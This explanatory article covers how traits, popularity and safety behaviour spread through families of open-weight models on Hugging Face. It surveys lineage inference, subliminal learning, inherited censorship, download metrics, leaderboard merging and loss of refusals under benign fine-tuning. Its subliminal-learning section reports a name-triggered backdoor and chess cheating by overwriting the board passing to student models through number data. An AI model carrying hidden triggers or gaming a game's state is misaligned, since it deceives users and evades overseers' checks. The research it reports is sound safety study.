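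Children in one family can inherit a lot from their parent even when the correlation is low, because a correlation only reflects differences between the children. All 143 models got most of their knowledge from Qwen2.5-7B. If every child were an exact copy of the same parent, there would be no differences for ancestry to predict.

The best method reached 0.72 in the Qwen family. It gives each model and each question a list of numbers, calculates the chance of a correct answer from the two lists, and adds a penalty when related models have very different lists. However, it also learns from each model's own answers to 1,000 of the questions, so the 0.72 doesn't measure inheritance. Tamura and colleagues estimate that including ancestry raises the correlation by up to 7–10 percentage points. Ancestry is therefore useful for deciding which of several hundred models to test first, but it can't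 replace testing them.

### Reading descent from the weights

Tamura and colleagues could only use models whose records named a parent. When a record doesn't name one, the weights often show where the model came from. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that a model's weights tend to be closer to its parent's than to its cousins'. An investigator can calculate the distance between the weights of each pair of models in a group, then join the models into the tree with the shortest total length. Ogawa and colleagues recovered every link in their 25 small family trees this way.

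The distance from parent to child is the same as the distance from child to parent, so this method shows that two models are related but not which came first. An earlier tool called MoTHer works out the direction from kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are among the weights. Ogawa and colleagues' method also finds the direction, by looking for traces of an ancestor's training examples, but its accuracy fell from 74% to 56% when they replaced those examples with similar ones that the models hadn't seen. An outside investigator will usually have only similar examples, or none.

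These test trees had seven or nine models each, and none was missing. When the models in between are private or deleted, as some are on a real hub, the shortest tree would probably connect a grandchild directly to its grandparent. Some people will also try to mislead the investigator. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a thief who puts a stolen model through several rounds of fine-tuning to disguise it, and a fraudster who claims to have made the parent of a successful model and offers a copy of that model's grandparent as proof. A simple comparison of weights could support the fraudster's claim, because the grandparent is a close relative.

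They solve this by constructing a third model with the weights *W*₀ + *P* − *C*, where *P* and *C* are the weights of the supposed parent and child, and *W*₀ is the weights from which the parent's training began. This model is meant to contain whatever the child lost or changed. They convert all three models' responses to the same inputs into lists of numbers, and check whether the parent's list is close to the sum of the other two. The test requires an authority that everyone trusts to keep the evidence, and access to *W*₀, which the public rarely has.

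### Traits that spread through data

A model can also pick up traits from another model without receiving any of its weights. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from training data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this **subliminal learning**. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models:

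1. Instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on those replies, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask this student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

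Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, and in up to 50.4% afterward. The same procedure had no effect for dolphins.

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, simplified here. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If we train the student to reduce the squared difference, one step changes its weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is a small positive number that sets the step size. The overlap between that change and Δ is *η*Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, which equals *η*‖*J*Δ‖² and can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, including lists of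 numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no further away. A student that starts from other weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument doesn't quite cover the wolf experiment, where the teacher got its trait from an instruction rather than a change in weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared starting point matters. They used small Pythia research models, some of which differ only in their initial weights or in the order of their training data. They compared students whose teacher loved a particular animal with control students, and counted the runs in which the student was more likely than any of the controls to name that animal.

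| Student compared with teacher | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits can transfer between models that don't share a base, but a shared base makes the transfer much stronger. Experiments with larger models mostly support this. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student were trained on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer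 in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, a model from another family.

A shared base model seems to matter less when the training data carry more information. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites earlier work in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Students from the teacher's own base had no consistent advantage with that method.

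Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, because in their experiments it depended on the size of the adapter and vanished with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full fine-tuning, so adapters can't be the whole explanation, but their model had only 160 million weights. The effect also depends on the prompt. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the standard system prompt it had seen in training, but in only 12.9% without it. This matters because people who download a model often write their own system prompts.

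In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits more worrying than a liking for wolves. They gave a teacher a simple backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, by training it to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time when the question contained one of the female names from the teacher's training, and never when it contained a man's name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess against a computer opponent, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Its students, also trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training.

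In both experiments the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than a published dataset would. When Dubiński and colleagues used plain number sequences for the backdoor, they needed 4.5 million of them instead of 90,000, and the French answers peaked at 17%. Some traits do pass easily through ordinary text. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1% after it trained on 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions from a model that was good at counting letters. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron, a different base, didn't improve.

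The conditions for subliminal learning are common on model hubs. Anyone who fine-tunes a Qwen model on text generated by another Qwen derivative has a teacher and a student with the same base. The parent field on Hugging Face names the model that supplied the weights, not the one that generated the data, so a trait could pass between branches of the family without a record. Biologists call the equivalent in bacteria horizontal gene transfer. Checking the data might not help, because it may contain nothing suspicious. Testing the student for the teacher's exact trait might not be enough either, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up related traits, such as a preference for a similar colour. It is unknown how much of this happens outside the laboratory. Real training sets are larger and more varied than lists of numbers, which could make transfer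 stronger or weaker.

### Chinese political refusals in Japanese models

The best-documented hidden trait in published derivatives so far is the refusal to discuss Chinese politics. Public AI services in China must uphold "socialist core values", and a 2024 technical standard requires their models to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, studied whether such refusals survive when foreign companies retrain Chinese models. They found 19 Japanese derivatives of Qwen and DeepSeek models, made by six companies, and tested four based on Qwen. They compared these with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama.

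Each model received 300 questions in Chinese, on subjects such as overthrowing the government and the status of Taiwan, and had to answer in Chinese. The questions came from a test set published by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University. Ito and Takaguchi searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" and "As an AI language model". The Chinese models refused or hedged in 40.7% of their answers, the Japanese derivatives in 11.7% and the Llama models in 5.8%.

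Retraining therefore seems to have removed most, but not all, of the political refusals. The comparison is rough because the Chinese group includes models from four developers, whereas a fair comparison would set each derivative against its own parent. The derivatives' average could also hide large differences, since it would be the same if three of them behaved like Llama and the fourth refused or hedged 29% of the time.

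Counting refusals, for example by searching for "I cannot answer", may also miss much of the censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored even when it ran on the researchers' own computers. Three other models had raised no safety objection to these prompts. In 97.3% of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and, instead of refusing, gave a stock answer favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

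Ito and Takaguchi attribute Qwen's popularity in Japan to its strong Japanese and a licence with fewer commercial restrictions than Llama's. If that is right, the Japanese companies probably didn't choose it for its political refusals, which spread by hitchhiking on traits the companies wanted. Retraining made the refusals less frequent, but a company that tested its model only in Japanese, on business tasks, might never notice those that remained.

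It is less clear whether political censorship also survives distillation, where a student model learns from the censored model's output but inherits none of its weights. Naseh and colleagues also tested the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their work as evidence that the censorship carried over. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a case where it did not. A DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China, but a model distilled from it said the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

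CTGT, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, appears to describe the same experiment in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The student, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, had a different base from its teacher, and the training data contained nothing politically sensitive about China. Based on research on subliminal learning, we would expect little or no transfer under those conditions. CTGT plans to repeat the test with Qwen as the student. If that student censors its answers, CTGT will have to check that it wasn't already doing so before the distillation.

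## Measures of a model's success, and the sizes and families they favour

Comparing parents with their children gives us the transmission part of the Price equation. To calculate selection we also need *w*, a measure of each model's success, and a hub offers several measures that can rank models very differently. In Laufer and colleagues' 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Laufer and colleagues suggest that people use the detector for content moderation. Moderation software can download a model millions of times without anyone wanting to change it. People who like FLUX.1-dev often train an adapter that gives it a new artistic style, and each adapter they publish counts as a child.

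The number of children a model has matters most for the next generation's traits, because only children carry a model's traits into new models. Downloads and paid use are better guides to which traits people encounter today.

### What adds one to the count

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models from the main developers. It counts every request for a model's files as a download, whether a person or a program sends it, and programs send a great many. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that search software uses to compare sentences, had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 85 a second.

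*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses a stricter count from Hugging Face's logs, which allows one download per user, per model, per day. By that rule, the whole hub had about 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. More than 7 million users a day, on average, would have had to download all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for it to reach 1.55 billion in seven months by the same rule.

theCUBE Research takes such numbers as a sign that companies have built a model into working software. That is probably true of many of these downloads, but others serve hardly any purpose. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests keep fetching an old model called OPT-125M that few people use. Downloads can also understate a model's use. A company that fetches a model once and runs it for a million customers adds one to the count, and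 people who get the model from another site, such as China's ModelScope, add nothing.

To keep old models from dominating the results, *Economies of Open Intelligence* mostly counts downloads only if the model was less than a year old at the time. However, Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that date. BERT, a Google language model that was on the hub by 2019, accounts for 2.9% of the downloads that pass the filter. Almost none of these should have passed, so the filter probably treats BERT as younger than it is. The wrong dates make the figures for the early years less reliable than those for 2024 and 2025.

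Likes come from people with an account, mostly around a model's launch. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B collected more than 13,000 in its first month, a record pace according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a news story about Hugging Face's autumn report. But popularity at launch is a poor predictor of downloads. theCUBE Research compared the 25 most liked models with the 25 most downloaded in 2026 and found only one on both lists. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded.

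The number of derivatives is closest to what a biologist would count, but it relies on the field that names a model's parent, which most uploaders leave blank. People also disagree about what to include. In August 2026, Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Alibaba may have included other websites, or every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Including every model with such a tag had raised Hugging Face's own count from 113,000 to more than 200,000 in the spring.

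Lambert and Brand use a stricter count that leaves out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies only repackaged to run on home computers. Even so, a burst of spam in June 2024 got past their filter. They date Qwen's first lead as a base model to the same month, but that lead probably came from this spam, because they also find that Meta's share of new derivatives peaked in the second half of 2024.

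We could also count a model's quantized copies, which reflect the demand for running it on cheap hardware, or at least the demand expected by the people who make the copies. Another option is to count the applications that use the model. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million small web applications, called Spaces, many of which use models from the hub. Counting Spaces would leave out the software that companies run privately, and would give an abandoned demonstration the same weight as a busy service.

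The closest thing to a measure of actual use is the number of tokens each model handles on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers pay to use models running on other companies' computers. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in August, but they had figures only for the ten most used open models each month, so the zero means only that no Meta model made the top ten. Token counts also favour models that reason at length before they answer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* does not use OpenRouter, because it has a limited range of customers and models and gives too much weight to models that aren't available through other paid services.

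| Measure | What adds one | A leader |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | A request for the model's files | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (2026) |
| Likes | A click by a registered user | DeepSeek-R1 (early 2026) |
| Derivatives | An upload that names the model as its parent | FLUX.1-dev (2025) |
| Tokens | A piece of text handled for a customer | DeepSeek's models (January 2026) |

### A few models take nearly everything

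By the summer of 2026, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the models had 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. Downloads are very unequal even among the successful models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026, the top ten had 24.8% of the group's downloads and the top hundred had 53.4%.

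*Economies of Open Intelligence* lists the top 200 models on Hugging Face for each of 265 weeks. The 2,875 different models on those lists took 49.6% of downloads, though they make up only about 0.15% of the hub. Hugging Face's spring report, which draws on this paper, probably makes a mistake in attributing that share to the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total.

The study also measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of every competitor's squared share. If four developers each have a quarter of the downloads, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and dividing one by the index gives the equivalent number of equal competitors. In 2021 the index for developers was about 0.3, equivalent to three or four equal competitors. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads in those years. After the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022, thousands of hobbyists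 began publishing image models and adapters, and the download share of developers outside the top twenty grew from about 20% to more than half. Concentration rose again in 2025, mainly because of DeepSeek and Qwen. The fall and later rise in concentration also appear when the researchers tighten the age filter to six months or drop it.

This concentration makes selection hard to measure, because any trait that the few leading models happen to share will look like an advantage.

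### Small models, and the computers people have

Small models have the most downloads by most counts. Among models whose size is known, those with fewer than 1 billion weights have had 83% of all downloads to date, according to 华尔街见闻, and those with more than 100 billion have had 1%. Much of this gap comes from models that aren't chatbots, such as the explicit-image detector and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which do narrow jobs that don't need a giant model. Among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, the most popular size class is 7 to 9 billion weights, with 33.8% of downloads. All the models with fewer than 10 billion weights together have about 75%.

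The mean size of a downloaded model nevertheless rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. The study attributes the higher mean to quantization and to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their weights for each token. But a single model could account for most of the increase. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights and had 2.8% of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025, which would contribute almost 19 billion to the mean. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of models, but it shows that the mean is a poor guide to the size of model a typical user downloads.

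Small models also have more downloads because developers release more of them. Hugging Face's spring report allowed for this by comparing only the ten most popular models in each size range. The median of those with 1 to 9 billion weights had about four times as many downloads as the median of those above 100 billion. Lambert and Brand's lists from May 2026 suggest a wider gap:

| Weights | Median downloads of the ten most popular models |
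|---|---|
| 1–5 billion | 60 million |
| 7–9 billion | 50 million |
| 100–250 billion | 5 million |
| More than 250 billion | 10 million |

These are lifetime totals, so they partly depend on how long each model has been available. Still, the largest class has twice as many downloads as the next largest, so a preference for smaller models can't fully explain the pattern. The largest class includes R1 and V3, the models that made DeepSeek famous, and their fame seems to have mattered more than their size.

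People may choose small models because they prefer them, or because their computers can't run anything bigger. At 16 bits per weight, R1 needs more than 1.3 terabytes of memory, which rules out almost every home computer. OpenRouter's customers don't face that limit, and they mostly use big models. In June 2025, V3 and R1 accounted for up to 75.6% of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's data. Xiaomi released a model with 309 billion weights in December 2025, and by January it accounted for 27.2%.

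Hardware limits therefore probably explain much of small models' success in the download figures. The comparison is imperfect, because people who are happy with a small model can run it at home and have little reason to pay OpenRouter. Some also prefer small models for good reasons, such as faster replies or keeping their data on their own machine. But if hardware is the main obstacle to using larger models, cheaper memory or better compression would shift downloads towards them even if people's preferences stayed the same.

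### Quantized copies as a way round the limit

*Economies of Open Intelligence* found that quantized models' share of downloads among the most popular models rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Over the same period, the share going to models made with adapters and similar low-compute methods rose from 6.1% to 8.8%. theCUBE Research reports that the number of repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) labelled as supporting GGUF, a file format popular for running quantized models at home, grew by 464%. The number linked to two standard training and fine-tuning libraries grew by about 16%. Some of the GGUF growth may come from uploaders labelling their files more carefully.

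Accounts that mainly repackage other people's models are now among the most successful on the hub. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of the downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most successful developer of original models. Together with two similar accounts, it had more than a fifth of these downloads. These accounts influence which models home users can easily run, and at what precision.

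Quantized copies get many downloads, but other models are almost never derived from them, so whether quantization counts as an advantage depends on the measure of success. The original model may still benefit if people try a quantized copy, like it and then fine-tune the original.

A download of a repackaged Qwen model can be credited to Alibaba or to the account that repackaged it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits the uploader in some analyses, and in others it follows the recorded parents back to the root. The second method is better for studying lineages, but if the uploader left the parent field blank, the credit stays with that account.

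### Chinese models and the rise of Qwen

All the recent measures show Chinese models ahead of American ones, but their share ranges from a sixth to almost three-quarters.

| What is divided up | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of new models of every kind | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% |
| The same, without makers who have no known country | August 2024 to August 2025 | 41% |
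| Downloads of about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| New derivatives of those language models | February 2026 | 70% |
| Tokens of the ten most used open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 73% |

The first two rows use data from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which credits more than half of downloads to unaffiliated users and online groups that have no country. Excluding these raises China's share from 17.1% to 41% and the American share from 15.8% to 38%. Hugging Face's spring report also gives China 41% of the past year's downloads, perhaps by the same calculation. The other rows come from Lambert and Brand, whose list of language models from the main developers leaves out most hobbyists, as well as the image generators and search models that make up a large part of the hub's downloads.

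A model's nationality is getting harder to define. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or converted from Chinese ones. The chipmaker AMD published many such conversions but no original model of that size. A count by publisher's headquarters treats all these derived models as American, although their weights, and presumably much of their behaviour, come from China.

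Qwen accounts for most of Chinese models' lead in derivatives. Lambert and Brand's monthly figures show three families in turn becoming the usual starting point for new derivatives. The French company Mistral had a 57% share in December 2023, Meta had 44% in August 2024, and Qwen had 69% in February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier. Qwen's total derivatives had passed 170,000 by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网.

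This is differential reproduction at the level of whole families. If most new language models start from Qwen, any trait that Qwen models share becomes more common, including the refusals on Chinese politics that survived in Japanese models. But Qwen's success depends on the number of base models as well as the number of derivatives each one has. Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, so the 151,448 derivatives average about 330 each. Much of Qwen's growth begins with new base models, which count as immigration in the terms of the Price equation. A developer that keeps adding them can overtake one that releases a few good ones.

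Qwen leads in downloads and derivatives, but DeepSeek and Xiaomi together had well over half of the tokens in OpenRouter's figures for January 2026. Meta, second in total downloads, had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. Lambert and Brand argue that all the usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. Their claim describes the competition between China and the United States reasonably well, but it describes the competition between model families poorly.

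Shares like these may not reflect people's preferences, as licences show. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to have more permissive licences than their parents. Yet *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models with open-use licences fell from 81.4% of popular downloads in the period up to 2022 to 55.1% in 2025. Over the same period, models with no recorded licence rose from 17.3% to 31.2%, and models whose licence restricts acceptable uses rose from zero to 9.7%. People probably wanted certain models, such as Meta's Llama, and accepted whatever licence came with them.

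### Early release and default choices

A model can also stay popular because it was there first. Once a tutorial or a piece of software uses a model, people who follow the tutorial or run the software will download it, even if a better one has come out since. According to Hugging Face's spring report, active interest in a model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release. Some models still remain at the top of the download rankings for years, and the main reason is probably that software downloads them automatically.

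By late May 2026, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 133.8 million downloads in the 20 months since its release, or 6.7 million a month. Its successor, Qwen3-8B, had 63 million in 13 months, or 4.8 million a month. The two models are nearly the same size and come from the same developer. Downloads in general were growing quickly, which should have helped the newer model. Qwen3-8B is also generally stronger, so the older model's lead is probably due to habit and existing software.

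Lambert (2026), in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*, proposed a way to compare models of different ages and sizes. In its current form, the metric is

RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

where *D* is the number of downloads that model *m* has had *t* days after its release, and *C*₁₀ is the number that the tenth-ranked model in the same size class *b* had at the same age. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week, when the tenth-ranked model of its class had about 24,000, so its score was about 7. The first version of the metric divided by the median of the top ten instead, which is a higher bar, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

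By this metric, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is one of the most successful releases. It scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, even though Qwen has far more downloads in total. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1, although its developer has 47% of all downloads in the largest size class. The metric removes the head start of older models and the advantage of small ones, but a famous name or inclusion in popular software still raises the score. Recent models also benefit because the hub has more users now than when some of the models they are compared with came out.

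### Does capability help?

If users choose the most capable model they can run, capability should be under strong selection. Lambert and Brand suggest that even a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people choose the best model by default. The order of events is consistent with this. On Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads the following summer.

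DeepSeek's V3, a very large model, put China ahead on Arena, but Qwen's small models brought in most of the downloads. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three other Chinese developers combined. DeepSeek's success may have given people more confidence in Chinese models generally, but that would be an effect of reputation.

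Some of the most capable open models have few downloads. According to 凤凰网, Moonshot's Kimi K3 solves 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, which puts it level with Z.ai's latest model. Yet Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot in the first seven months of 2026. Kimi K3 only came out at the end of that period, but Moonshot had already released other large, highly regarded models. Few people can run models of that size, so this comparison can't separate the effect of capability on downloads from the effect of hardware requirements either.

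The case that capability drives a model's success is stronger on OpenRouter, where a customer can often switch models by changing a line of code, without downloading anything. Meta's models dropped out of the top ten there within months of Llama 4's release, but people on Hugging Face kept downloading and building on them. Quality and price probably matter most where switching is this easy, although fashion can also spread faster there.

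Researchers could settle the question by taking models of the same size, licence and release month, from about equally well-known developers, and checking whether those with higher benchmark scores go on to have more downloads or children. Lambert and Brand instead compare trends in performance with trends in adoption, and many other things changed at the same time. One reading that fits all the evidence is that a model has to be roughly as good as its rivals to be considered, and after that its size, licence and reputation matter more than a few extra points on a benchmark. The evidence is too weak to call this even a best guess.

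Open models are becoming more capable. According to 凤凰网, the leading ones match the scores of the best closed models after two to five months. This progress comes mainly from developers releasing new base models, so it isn't evidence of selection on the hub.

### Merging for the leaderboard

For a while, hobbyists who merged models selected them for their benchmark scores. Hugging Face launched its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, ran the tests for free and published the ranking. By early 2024, merges filled many of the top places among models with about 7 billion weights. Merging costs almost nothing, so a hobbyist could combine two high-scoring models in dozens of proportions, submit the results and then merge the best of them with somebody else's best model.

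This process can raise scores without producing better models, partly through luck. If 100 merges are equally good but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest-scoring one will be about 1.25 points above the average. Contamination is a worse problem. If an ancestor's training data included questions from the test, its merges can inherit some of the memorised answers, and people who choose models by score will keep choosing that ancestor's descendants, which spreads the memorised answers further.

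Hugging Face let visitors hide merges from its leaderboard. It replaced the leaderboard's tests with harder ones in June 2024 and closed the leaderboard in 2025. Merges remained popular with people submitting models, and made up more than half of the Qwen family in Tamura and colleagues' study, which used the leaderboard's results.

Merges apparently did less well in downloads than on the leaderboard. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that they had 3.8% of popular downloads in 2023, 1.4% in 2024, when many of the leaderboard's top models were merges, and 1.3% in 2025. These figures include image generators, so they could hide a modest rise among language models, but they give no sign that success on the leaderboard brought merges a large number of users.

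## Safety behaviour lost as a side effect of fine-tuning and merging

Refusal could become rarer on a hub if ordinary retraining weakened it more often than strengthened it, even if safe and unsafe models had the same number of downloads and children. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally make safety-trained chat models comply with more harmful requests. They suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful might work against its training to be harmless, but they didn't test which explanation was right.

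### General instructions and narrow tasks

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in November. They fine-tuned eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, on five harmless datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain varied instructions with answers, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. Each run trained a LoRA adapter on 1,600 examples, with three runs for every combination of model and dataset. They also fully fine-tuned two of the models on the three instruction datasets, for a total of 138 fine-tunes.

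Each model then answered 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether each answer gave any real help. The table covers four of the eight models and shows the share of requests that got such help, which the researchers call harmful compliance.

| Model | Before | LoRA, instruction data | Full fine-tuning, instruction data | LoRA, maths or medical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 54–84% | 0.3–1.4% |
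| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 41–71% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | not tested | 22–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | not tested | 0.3–1.0% |

After 200 training steps on the Alpaca dataset, Llama-3.1-8B responded to a request for help with a bank robbery by starting to list instructions, although nothing in the dataset describes robbing banks as acceptable. The model still refused the request after the same amount of training on maths problems.

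Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 fine-tunes. The result depends on more than the type of data. Maths problems raised compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. Two people who follow the same tutorial could therefore publish derivatives that refuse at noticeably different rates.

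### What the model keeps

A model that refuses less may have stopped recognising harmful requests, or it may recognise them and help anyway. Cao and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Give the original model harmful and harmless requests, and record its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) at two points. One is the last token of the request. The other is the last token before the answer begins, where the model works out its first word.
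2. At each point, fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that tells harmful requests from harmless ones by a weighted sum of the activations.
3. Apply the same probe, unchanged, to every fine-tune.

To measure how well a probe separates the two kinds of request, they took the difference between its average scores for each kind and divided it by the spread of the scores. They then divided the fine-tuned model's separation by the original model's, so a value of 1 means no change.

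Measured at the end of the request, this ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 fine-tunes, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Measured just before the answer, its median was 0.38 in the fine-tunes whose compliance had risen by at least 10 points and 0.87 in the rest. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and those the model went on to help with had moved furthest.

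So the fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but are less likely to refuse the harmful ones. This is evidence against forgetting, if forgetting means losing the ability to make that distinction. Recognising harm and refusing to help are separate traits, and derivatives inherit the first almost perfectly but often lose much of the second. Most safety tests count refusals, which doesn't show whether a derivative has lost both traits or only the tendency to refuse.

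One reason for caution is that a probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. The probes also did worse on requests from sources they hadn't been fitted to, where the ratio at the end of the request fell to a median of 0.84. Fine-tuning also seems to disturb the point just before the answer in general, because a probe for request length, which has nothing to do with harm, lost some of its separation there too. However, its losses followed the loss of refusal much less closely.

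### Why refusals might be easy to overwrite

One explanation is that models learn to refuse in a very narrow way. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave 1,000 harmful instructions to Llama-3-8B and found that half of its replies began with "I cannot provide information". With ordinary instructions, the most common five-word opening appeared in only about 1% of replies.

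They then compared how a model learns different replies to harmful requests. The model learned a fixed refusal within about 100 steps, and a fixed but irrelevant sentence just as fast. The gradient, which measures how strongly an example pushes on the weights, was also similar for a fixed refusal (58.6) and an arbitrary fixed string (54.4), but it was only 7.3 for a reply that explained what was wrong with the particular request. They argue that a stock refusal has little connection to the rest of what the model knows, so it is easy to learn and overwrite.

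If that is right, explanatory refusals should survive further training better than stock ones, but the evidence is mixed. The researchers trained versions of three models to give one kind of refusal or the other, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples. In Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful replies rose from 42% to 80% with stock refusals, and from 35% to 61% with explanatory ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose slightly more with explanatory refusals (30 points) than with stock ones (26 points), and the explanatory version ended up safer only because it had started safer.

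*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply, which would fit the probe results, or it may depend on a small number of weights. Fine-tuning may also move a model back towards what it learned in its much longer first stage of training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a finding that training examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting weaken safety the most. These explanations could all be true, and it isn't clear how much each contributes.

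### The disagreement about maths

The finding about mathematical formatting is hard to reconcile with the results of Cao and colleagues, who found that maths problems did almost no damage in most of the models they tested. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also conflicts with their results, as it reports that maths problems raised harmful compliance in both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The sharpest conflict is with *RefusalGuard* (2026), in which Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MedQA. Their models complied with 33–39% of harmful requests, compared with less than 2% for Cao and colleagues.

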